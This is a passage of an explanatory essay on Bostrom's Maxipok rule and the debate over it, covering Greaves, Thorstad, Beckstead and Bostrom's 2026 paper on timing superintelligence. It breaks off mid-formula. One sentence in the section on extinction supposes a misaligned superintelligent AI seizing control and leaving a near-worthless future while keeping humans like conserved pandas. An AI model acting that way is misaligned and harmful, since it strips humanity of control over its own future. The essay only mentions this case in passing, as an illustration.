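# The Maxipok principle and the assumption that long-run futures are either near-worthless or near-best

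## The rule and what counts as an "OK outcome"

Maxipok is a rule of thumb for people who want to do as much good as they can while counting everyone's interests equally. It is meant to help them decide which problems to put first when time and money are limited. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the name, which is short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome".

The best-known version of the rule is in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), which advises anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind to "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", and defines an OK outcome as "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". An existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential for desirable development. A person who follows the rule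 therefore divides all possible futures into acceptable and catastrophic ones, and tries to make an acceptable one more likely without considering how good it would be. The main dispute is whether this division ignores anything important, and MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that it ignores a good deal.

Bostrom describes Maxipok as at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", since there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He considers it useful for setting priorities, because unrestricted altruism is scarce and he does not want people to waste it on projects that feel good and achieve little.

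The name invites confusion with maximin, an older rule on which one chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome, however unlikely the worst case may be. Bostrom rejects maximin here because nobody can bring existential risk down to zero. A physical change in the vacuum of space, triggered a billion years ago in some remote galaxy, could reach Earth at any moment and end everything. Extinction is therefore the worst case whatever anyone does, and under maximin the best action is whichever one turns out best if extinction is imminent. We ought all to start partying, which Bostrom finds tempting but implausible. Maxipok avoids this result because it works with probabilities: a risk that no action can change is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. (Welfare economists also use "maximin" for John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off classes in society. Bostrom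 notes that the criticism need not touch that version.)

### Expected value and the long run

MacAskill and Assadi restate Maxipok as a rule for "pursuing the impartial good". The impartial good is the value of an outcome when nobody's welfare gets extra weight because of who they are or when they live. Bostrom uses a simple version in which a life usually has positive value, two similar lives have twice the value of one, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. A parent deciding what to do for a child is not usually pursuing the impartial good, in which case the rule does not apply. Caring about good outcomes also does not commit anyone to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. MacAskill (2025) makes this point about a related project in *Better Futures*, where he says that one can ask how to make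 the future go well and still think that special obligations, or limits on permissible means, sometimes come first.

Nobody knows how the future will go, so we need a way to compare actions under uncertainty. The standard way is to calculate each action's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A project with a 1 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so it ranks above a project certain to save 50.

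In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes Maxipok as a heuristic for approximating the choice with the highest expected value. Suppose, for simplicity, that every catastrophe is worth nothing and every OK outcome is worth the same amount, V. If p is the probability of an OK outcome, the expected value of the future is p × V. As long as V is fixed, whatever raises p the most also raises expected value the most. If our actions can also change V, the heuristic may fail.

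The rule has mostly attracted people who accept some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in today's most important decisions. In the strong form that MacAskill and Assadi discuss, those effects matter most in such decisions. Longtermists reason that the future could contain vastly more lives than the present, so losing it would be worse than almost any ordinary loss. Strong longtermism does not by itself entail Maxipok, because a longtermist could agree that the future may be this large and still think that improving its quality, given survival, is more promising than making survival more likely.

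Writers in this debate often score each future as a fraction of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) place the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future near-best if it achieves at least 90 per cent of that value. Near-term extinction has a value of zero.

Gambles define the scores between 0, for extinction, and 1, for the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill count a very good future as more than twice as good as a lesser one if a 50–50 gamble between the very good future and extinction is better than a guarantee of the lesser one. By the same method, a future scores 0.3 if having it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Futures worse than extinction score below zero.

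Moorhouse warns against assuming that a low score means a bleak world. Our own world, with all the harm and pain removed, might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. Yet the joy, freedom and discovery in a low-scoring future could be much greater than anything people have enjoyed so far.

### Extinction and the other catastrophes

MacAskill and Assadi point out that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. For example, a superintelligent AI with goals at odds with ours could take control and create a future of almost no value, but conserve *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. This would be an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose its potential, even though the species survived.

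The extinction of *Homo sapiens* is not sufficient for an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life. If our descendants changed so much that biologists would no longer class them with us, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but the result might be very desirable. Permanently preventing that kind of change might itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom also counts a civilisation as an existential success if it realises a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies out when the universe runs out of usable energy. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) keeps Bostrom's definition of existential risk and treats the term as closely related to extinction but separate from it in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the causes and likelihood of extinction.

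Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes. He defines them in terms of technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible.

*Human extinction* means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity, for instance because a weapon built with advanced biotechnology kills everyone. *Permanent stagnation* means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse and fail to recover, or a stable global regime might permanently block further technological change.

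In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which machines without conscious experience replace biological intelligence. Such a world could be immensely wealthy, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them, perhaps after meeting a hostile extraterrestrial civilisation. Bostrom includes this class mainly for completeness, because he thinks people today can affect what happens after maturity only by making sure that humanity reaches it in good condition.

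An observer with no moral opinions could, in principle, check whether humanity had gone extinct or stagnated, but identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires judging what is valuable. Nearly everyone would agree that something had gone badly wrong if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology went unused. Some of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation are much harder to judge, such as minds far less happy than they could have been, or vast numbers of very happy minds in a world that lacks some other crucial ingredient of a maximally valuable future. People who disagree about what makes a life go well, or about how much the number of lives matters, will disagree about which of these futures are catastrophes.

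Bostrom's sense of "OK" differs from the everyday one. A world might stop developing somewhat above the present level of technology and stay there, in comfort, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Its inhabitants might have no complaints, but this would be permanent stagnation, and so not an OK outcome in Bostrom's sense.

### Where the line for "drastic" falls

Bostrom does not say how much potential humanity must lose before the loss is drastic. A dismal flaw is one that leaves "but a small part" of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised, which suggests a low threshold for OK outcomes. Other authors have read the concept in the same way. MacAskill describes an existential catastrophe as a near-total loss of value. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, describes it as a loss that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would.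 "Roughly" leaves the threshold imprecise, and a future worth 0.3 of the best is OK if the threshold is 0.1 but a catastrophe if it is 0.5.

The choice of what counts as an "OK outcome" can reverse the rule's advice. The table below uses invented figures. It assumes that only extinction scores zero and that all futures in which humanity survives are equally good.

| Option | Chance of survival | Score if humanity survives | Expected value | Chance of an OK outcome, line at 0.1 | Chance of an OK outcome, line at 0.5 |
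|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reduce extinction risk | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Improve the future a little | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Improve the future a lot | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the threshold for an OK outcome is 0.1, someone following Maxipok reduces extinction risk, although both ways of improving the future have a higher expected value. If the threshold is 0.5, they choose the best option, which is to improve the future a lot. But if that option is unavailable, the higher threshold makes the remaining three look equally hopeless, even though one of them is 50% better than doing nothing.

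So moving the threshold for an "OK outcome" does not solve the problem. A low threshold groups futures of very different quality together as acceptable, and a high one groups them together as catastrophic. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the underlying point about their own threshold, which is half the value of the best feasible future. Going from 10 to 20 per cent of that value is worth as much as going from 45 to 55 per cent, but only the second change crosses the threshold.

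The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the fullest treatment of the definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a working paper that *The Monist* published in 2024. She tests several candidate definitions against cases. Extinction alone is too narrow, since a permanent totalitarian regime could be similarly bad. Any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value is too broad. Helping a stranger across the road might, through a chain of unforeseeable accidents, lead to a global dictatorship a century later, and it seems odd to call the help a catastrophe.

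Bostrom's own word, "potential", has a different problem. One natural reading is that humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best possible future is as good as before, because the dictatorship could be overthrown, yet the takeover surely counts as an existential catastrophe. The takeover has lowered the probability of good futures. Greaves therefore concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that the term "expected value" is less confusing.

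On the definition that Greaves prefers, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Immediate, painless extinction serves as the baseline. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if humanity goes extinct now]),

where E[V] is the expected value of the future on present evidence and α is the "large fraction". The "if" is causal. Suppose that a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent and that the public then finds out. The discovery is terrible news, but it does not make the future any worse, so on Greaves's definition the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery is not.

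Greaves's definition makes the concept more exact but gives no natural threshold. Greaves leaves α vague on purpose because the concept itself is vague, and either 50 or 90 per cent would be reasonable. The definition also measures the loss as a fraction of the value we currently expect, whereas the scores above measure a future against the best feasible one. With α at 50 per cent and extinction counted as zero, an event that fixes the future's value at 0.3 of the best is an existential catastrophe if we now expect 0.8, but an improvement if we expect only 0.2.

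None of this would matter much if very few futures lay near the line. Lines at 0.1 and 0.5 would then divide futures in the same way. If futures within each group also varied little in value, making the good group more likely would capture nearly all the value that anyone could add. MacAskill and Assadi use "Dichotomy" for the assumption that, whatever we do, possible futures cluster at near-zero value and at one very high value, with little between. In a 2013 comment attached to Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Bostrom acknowledged that if likely futures vary continuously in how good they are, the concept of existential risk becomes "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices".

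## Why existential risk was put first, 2002 to 2013

Maxipok first appeared near the end of Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a long survey of threats to humanity. The wording was almost the same as in 2013, with "disaster" instead of "catastrophe", but the argument for the rule changed considerably between the two versions.

In 2002 the argument's premises were that an existential catastrophe is fairly likely and that it would be enormously bad. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability below 25 per cent, though he called this a subjective opinion and added that even 1 per cent would justify serious attention. He complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He suspected that people neglect the subject for poor reasons, such as finding the work less gratifying than other kinds of charity because existential risks do not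 yet cause anyone to suffer.

To compare a small reduction in existential risk with, say, curing a disease, one needs an estimate of how much the future could contain. The judgment that an existential catastrophe would be "enormously bad" is too vague for that comparison.

### Speed against safety

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) gave a reason for putting existential risk first, but he began with what looks like an argument for faster technological development. Stars are burning in empty space, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people with good lives, so every year of delay is a loss.

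He estimated the loss from delay for the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy and has roughly 10^13 stars. Computers built around one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated people and the whole supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also made an estimate with 10^10 biological humans around each star. The loss is still more than 10^13 lives per second.

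On these figures, bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But Bostrom argued that the risk of never settling space matters far more than delay. He claimed that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

He did not write out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a settled civilisation would produce value at a constant rate of w per year, until a fixed date T years from now. Let p be the probability that humanity gets that far. The expected value of the future is then p × w × T. Raising p by 0.01, at the cost of a delay of D years, changes this to (p + 0.01) × w × (T − D). The exchange is worthwhile if

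D < 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01).

Galaxies last for billions of years, so we can take T to be one billion years. Since p + 0.01 cannot be more than 1, the longest acceptable delay is at least 10 million years. If the extra percentage point raises p from 0.50 to 0.51, that limit is almost 20 million years.

Because the rate w has dropped out, the huge numbers of lives per second don't affect this comparison. All that matters is that the future could last far longer than any delay we might cause, and Bostrom put such delays at years or decades. He concluded that utilitarians could replace their aim of maximising total wellbeing with the simpler aim "Minimize existential risk!"

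The conclusion rests only on the assumptions that value adds up across lives and does not depend on when people live them, so it does not require utilitarianism. Bostrom thought that a weaker form of each assumption would be enough.

The quality of the settled civilisation plays only a small part in the argument. Bostrom assumed that its members would have lives at least worth living, then compared reaching that civilisation sooner with raising the chance of reaching it at all.

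### A millionth of a percentage point

The 2013 paper extended the comparison to ordinary good works, this time starting from a future without space travel or simulated minds. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people throughout. That gives 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^-8. Therefore, Bostrom reasoned, reducing existential risk by that amount is worth at least

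10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million.

He then repeated the exercise with 10^52 lives, an estimate that includes space settlement and minds running on computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, he wrote, cutting risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10^20 lives. (Multiplying his figures actually gives 10^30, so he understated the result.)

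Bostrom suggested from this that the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He added that saving a billion people would itself raise or lower existential risk, and that this side effect would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit. In a note, he warned that theories of this kind have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. The warning applies especially to the second calculation, which depends heavily on a probability of 10^-20.

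By 2013 Bostrom had compared reducing existential risk with faster progress and with ordinary benefits, and had given it priority both times. In the three papers, he never compared it with a lasting improvement to a civilisation that would survive anyway. He came close when he observed that persistent inefficiencies add up to a very large loss because the future may be so long, but he used the point to explain why a badly flawed future counts as a catastrophe even without extinction.

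The same multiplication applies to improving people's lives. If 10^16 people will live, making each life better by one part in a hundred million adds as much value as 10^8 extra lives. The size of the future alone is therefore not a reason to prioritize survival over quality of life.

### Keeping options open

Another argument in the 2013 paper does not depend on an estimate of how many people will live. Bostrom pointed out that our present ideas about value may be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. He asked readers to suppose a perfectly reliable genie offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but was dismal.

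If we are this uncertain, there is value in being able to choose later, when we know more. Economists call this option value. Extinction destroys all of it, and a permanent repressive regime might destroy most of it. If humanity survives, a later generation that decided humanity should not continue could still act on that decision. Bostrom remarked that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, for the unlikely case that long deliberation favoured using them. People who are unsure whether the future will be good can therefore still have a strong reason to prevent extinction now.

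Bostrom wanted humanity to keep advancing while keeping its options open. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could burn less fuel and hover for a while, but it would crash when the fuel ran out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Similarly, he wanted humanity to reach a state with more knowledge, sounder judgement, better coordination and more powerful technology, without corrupting its values.

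This argument supports more than Maxipok. Bostrom wrote of preserving "and ideally improving" our ability to recognise value and steer towards it, and improving that ability could be worthwhile even if it did nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The argument is also weaker if later generations are unlikely to look for better futures, or to choose the ones they find, because keeping their options open is then worth less.

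### If the danger never passes

The calculation with 10^16 lives treats a reduction in risk as a chance of securing the entire future. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objects that this holds only for cumulative risk, the probability that a catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years. People today can affect mainly the risk in their own century. Humanity would then have to survive every later century too, and a billion years contains ten million of them. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving them all, the risk per century would have to be less than about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent.

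Thorstad works out what follows in *High risk, low reward* (2023), using a model that he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has value v. Each century also carries the same probability r of extinction, after which there is no more value. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 per cent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

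Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. The probability of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it secures this century's value, v, and puts humanity back in the position from which it started, with a future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The gain is therefore

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

Removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value, whatever the level of risk. When risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but survivors can expect a shorter future.

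If we measure risk reduction in percentage points instead of fractions, it is worth less when risk is high. Removing one point is worth 0.5v when r is 2 per cent and 0.05v when r is 20 per cent. If a billion people live for a hundred years, v is 10^9 lives. With r at 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point then gains 50 lives in expectation, whereas the 2013 calculation gave a hundred million.

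Later centuries may be worth far more than this one, for instance because people settle other planets. *High risk, low reward* includes a case where value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread out at a steady speed in every direction. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 60v if r is 20 per cent and about 75 million v if r is 0.2 per cent, so higher risk still makes the reduction worth much less.

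The most promising reply is that r will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described the present as a "time of perils", in which humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself without becoming wise enough to avoid it. If we get through, the danger may fall to a much lower level. Suppose that the perilous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and that the era afterwards is worth S. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk now gains

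f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S.

The first term is always less than v. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, f × r, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe era. It can be very large only if the danger passes soon and later risk is very low. The table shows the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20 per cent during the dangerous centuries.

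| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. Space settlement would protect us from asteroids, but he thinks it would do little in the near term against engineered pandemics or hostile superintelligent AI, the risks that worry pessimists most. Greater political unity would help, since each country now has too little reason to protect everyone else. But a few countries already contain a large share of the world's people, so he estimates that uniting all countries would make safety at most twenty times as important to those in charge. In *High risk, low reward*, he leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the perilous period, saying it raises too many questions for one paper.

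That possibility is central to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply arguing that we should give non-trivial credence to a future in which extinction risk is close to zero, perhaps because of very advanced AI. Even a small credence can add a lot of expected value. If the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to one in a million per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would gain about 16,000v. A 1 per cent chance of that scenario therefore adds about 160v to the expected gain. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

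For anyone who maximises expected value, this seems a good answer. Thorstad would need to be nearly certain that lasting safety is out of reach, and his arguments against particular routes to it do not justify that much certainty. But he is right that the 2013 calculation was less conservative than it looked. Its assumptions about population and technology were cautious, but it also assumed that people who escape catastrophe now will probably keep escaping it.

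His objection also does little to settle whether survival should come before quality, because a short future makes lasting improvements less valuable too. With r at 20 per cent in every century, making every future century 10 per cent better gains 0.4v. Removing 10 per cent of the risk in every century gains about 0.56v, and doing so only in this century gains 0.1v. Thorstad expects his models to lower the value of other efforts to improve the long-run future. The objection is mainly a challenge to longtermism, and it matters for Maxipok because most of Maxipok's supporters are longtermists.

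### People who already exist

All these calculations count it as a loss if people who could have lived never do. Person-affecting views reject this. On the version that Bostrom considered in 2003, our obligations are primarily to people who exist now and those who will exist. Including the second group makes little practical difference, because almost any important decision affects who meets whom and when they have children. The people who are born would not have existed if we had chosen differently, so they cannot say that the decision made them worse off. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills.

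Extinction is still very bad on a person-affecting view. Bostrom supposed that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a total loss of 240 billion years. But he put this in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with a person-affecting view should therefore regard existential risk as one very important problem among others, and choose what to work on according to where they could help most.

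The answer changes if some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settled universe, for example because scientists learn to reverse ageing. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent, and the benefit to those people could be astronomical. Safety then matters more, but so does speed, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives miss that benefit. A utilitarian who counts all possible future lives should still always choose safety when the two conflict. On a person-affecting view, one has to weigh the risk that people alive today die in a global catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first.

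Bostrom had noticed the problem a year earlier, in 2002. If a desirable future must include the people now alive, he wrote, then even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years later could count as an existential catastrophe, because nearly all of them would be dead. He left open whether to define "desirable" that way.

More than two decades later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, used the person-affecting perspective to ask when people should launch AI far more capable than humans. He compared the decision to that of a patient considering risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching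 it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on curing ageing. If success adds only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk is 33 per cent.

The choice is less stark when waiting makes the technology safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the initial risk is 20 per cent and a little over nine years when it is 50 per cent. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully, since safety researchers may learn most when they can study the actual system.

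About 2.5 per cent of people die each year in this model, so when the risk from AI is low, reducing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about five months. The 2003 estimate, which counted all possible future lives, was at least 10 million years.

In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he still cites his 2003 paper to support the point that very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective. In his introduction to the forum version of the 2026 paper, he says he had planned to cover that perspective too, but left it for future work "which might never get done".

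## The objection from smaller lasting changes and Bostrom's reply, 2013

The philosopher Nick Beckstead compared preventing a catastrophe with improving a civilisation that would survive anyway, a comparison Bostrom had left out. In his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead agreed with Bostrom that what matters most is how our actions affect the far future, but denied that this makes reducing existential risk the top priority. He made the same case more briefly in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, which he posted online in May 2013 with Bostrom's reply.

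### Changing course and moving faster

Curing a child's blindness has what Beckstead calls proximate benefits, which are fairly predictable and arrive fairly soon, such as a better life for the child. It may also speed up development. The child may grow up to be more productive, so that the country's economy grows very slightly faster and some inventions arrive earlier. The world would then move along the same path sooner, whereas a trajectory change alters the path itself.

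Beckstead uses the world's "trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the future unfolds. He suggests picturing a set of graphs that track people's wealth, happiness and technology over time, along with how well things are going overall.

If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so his work only sped up development. By contrast, the particular group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written something else, and the document is now hard to amend. Beckstead's other main example is the rise of Christianity, which made certain moral ideas part of a dominant world religion when history could have gone another way.

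Social scientists call this path dependence, and their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. The layout suited early typewriters, many people learned it, and now it would be too much trouble for everyone to switch, even to something better. Beckstead was interested in effects that last far longer.

Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change, and losing a well-loved species of dolphin as a much smaller one. His revised argument depends on this wider sense of the term, though many later writers use it only for lasting changes made in ways other than preventing existential catastrophe.

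### The weak step

Beckstead set out Bostrom's argument in six steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. In expectation, humanity's future influence is astronomically large.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically large.
3. If the future is worth that much, what matters most is maximising humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of our actions reduce existential risk by amounts that are not ridiculously small.
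5. If maximising potential matters most, and some actions reduce existential risk by such amounts, then which action is best depends mainly on how each affects existential risk.
6. Therefore, which action is best depends mainly on how each affects existential risk.

Beckstead thought step 5 was the weak one. It would follow if reducing existential risk were the most effective way to increase humanity's potential, but nothing in the first four steps shows that. He accepted that preventing extinction would be far better than improving social norms so that the future goes one millionth better. That makes extinction the bigger problem, which is only a weak reason to work on it first. We also need to know how hard each problem is, how much effort others are already making, and how much difference extra resources would make.

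His own figures show how close the comparison could be. In the dissertation he gives humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 100 trillion. The expected length of the future is then at least

0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion = 10 billion years.

Reducing existential risk by one in a million therefore adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation. Making the present century go twice as well is worth only 100 years, and Beckstead doubted that anyone could speed up progress by more than a few decades. So reducing existential risk is worth far more than proximate benefits or faster development, if we ignore their indirect effects. But a change in values that made the whole future one millionth better would also be worth 10,000 years.

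Beckstead proposed replacing the last three steps:

4′. Some of our actions change our development trajectory by amounts that are not ridiculously small.

5′. If maximising potential matters most, and some actions change our trajectory by such amounts, then which action is best depends mainly on how each affects our trajectory.

6′. Therefore, which action is best depends mainly on how each affects our trajectory.

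The revised conclusion, 6′, is more plausible than 6 because it is weaker. Anyone who accepts 6 should also accept 6′, since every effect on existential risk is also an effect on our trajectory. But if the best project slightly improved values without changing the risk of catastrophe, 6′ would still be true and 6 would be false. However, 6′ gives less guidance, because a donor who accepts it still has to work out whether to fund asteroid tracking or better schools.

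### Broad and targeted work

Beckstead thought his argument favoured broad work over targeted work, but not conclusively. Targeted work aims at a specific effect on the far future, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Broad work, such as improving education or promoting economic growth, relies on ripple effects that nobody can trace in detail.

It makes sense to list the largest existential risks and study how to reduce each one. Beckstead thought this approach was less promising for smaller trajectory changes, because there are so many possibilities and their importance is rarely clear in advance. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. When the framers met to write the US Constitution, people could see that it might matter for a long time, but they would have struggled to say which measures would do the most good. Beckstead therefore suggested improving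 things that help in many situations, including science, parenting, political systems and humanitarian values.

He also warned against ignoring the indirect effects of ordinary progress. Suppose that over the next century there is a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. If getting through this period a year faster cuts the chance of war by one hundredth, extinction risk falls by

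0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-8,

which is worth 100 expected years of civilisation. The direct benefit was one year. Beckstead was open to someone else's calculation showing a loss of 100 years instead. He just thought it unlikely that the effects would cancel out.

This is a weak point in the case for broad work. If we can't tell whether faster progress helps or harms, its large effects are no reason to pursue it. Better values and better cooperation seem safer, but Beckstead had little evidence about how much they would change the far future. In July 2013 he told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, that one useful project would be to study unprecedented challenges in civilisation's past and find out what helped people cope. Factors he thought might have helped included people's motives, tools, access to information and how well placed they were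 to cooperate. He had given a talk on the subject four days earlier, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), but described its contents as preliminary thoughts.

### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead e-mailed his argument to Bostrom before posting it, and Bostrom suggested publishing his own reply alongside it. Bostrom first complained about method, writing that anyone can make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it until it amounts only to "do what is best", at which point the analytic philosopher has achieved "perfect sterility". He argued that we have to look at the world as well as at our concepts to get something useful.

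This is a reasonable defence of a rule of thumb, which is supposed to save people from working everything out from scratch. But 6′ is a more substantial claim than "do what is best". Under 6′, immediate benefits still matter much less than long-run effects, which most people would find surprising. And if facts about the world justify a narrower rule, Bostrom needed to say which facts.

He next pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes. This covers the largest changes but not Beckstead's main examples, which are not drastic losses of potential. They are changes in values and norms that make the future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth better or worse.

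Bostrom then said the usefulness of his concept depended on a sharp division between very good and very bad futures, which *Beyond Existential Risk* later called Dichotomy. He accepted that without that division, people would need "a more complicated calculation".

Bostrom gave two reasons for expecting a sharp division between near-worthless and near-best futures. One was that "extinction is quite dichotomous". Humanity does either die out or survive, but this only accounts for the futures at the bottom. The futures in which it survives could still be spread over the whole range from terrible to superb.

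His other reason concerned those surviving futures. He wrote that there is "a thought" that many sufficiently good civilisations would over time "asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a civilisation that starts out good enough would keep correcting its mistakes until it was doing almost as well as possible.

This would greatly affect the value of smaller changes. Suppose that a civilisation will last 10 billion years, that each year counts equally, and that better values would raise its score from 0.4 to 0.6 of the best feasible future. If the improvement lasts throughout, it is worth 0.2, as much as adding 20 percentage points to the chance of getting the best future instead of extinction. If the civilisation would have reached the best track anyway, the improvement only gives it a head start. Suppose this head start shrinks steadily to nothing over the first million years. The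 average gain in that period is 0.1, and the period is one ten-thousandth of the civilisation's life, so the improvement is worth 0.00001, as much as adding a thousandth of a percentage point to that chance.

Bostrom gave no argument that civilisations would behave like this. He worded the claim cautiously, speaking of "many" civilisations and only of "sufficiently good" ones.

Bostrom also conceded that reducing the probability of outcomes with negative value is obviously important. Maxipok gives this no special weight, because it treats every catastrophe alike. Turning a future with a score of −1 into painless extinction gains as much value as turning extinction into the best feasible future, but the first change does not make an OK outcome more likely.

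Bostrom also accepted that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and the value of the long-run outcome might vary with them. This is very close to Beckstead's objection. Bostrom regarded such effects as second-order, and thought their size depended partly on unsettled questions about what is valuable. He suggested aiming for a civilisation that people could trust to resolve moral uncertainty well where possible and otherwise find widely acceptable compromises.

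Bostrom's last point was that Maxipok favours neither direct nor indirect methods. Someone who wants to minimise existential risk could fund asteroid defence, but might do better by improving education or international cooperation. Beckstead added a note to his post acknowledging this. The choice between broad and targeted work is therefore separate from the choice between Maxipok and the wider aim of improving our trajectory, although Beckstead tended to treat them as one in his arguments.

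### How much confidence the argument needs

Beckstead replied that a key question was whether advanced civilisations could settle into a wide range of lasting states or would naturally converge on something close to the best. He wrote that unless we can be highly confident of convergence, the size of the future alone can't make us confident that existential risk should come first.

An invented example helps to show how much confidence is enough. One project adds a percentage point to humanity's chance of survival. Another makes the future better by 0.05, but only if civilisations do not converge. Let c be the probability of convergence, and suppose that a surviving civilisation scores 1 if it converges and 0.4 if it does not. The survival project gains

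0.01 × (c + 0.4 × (1 − c)),

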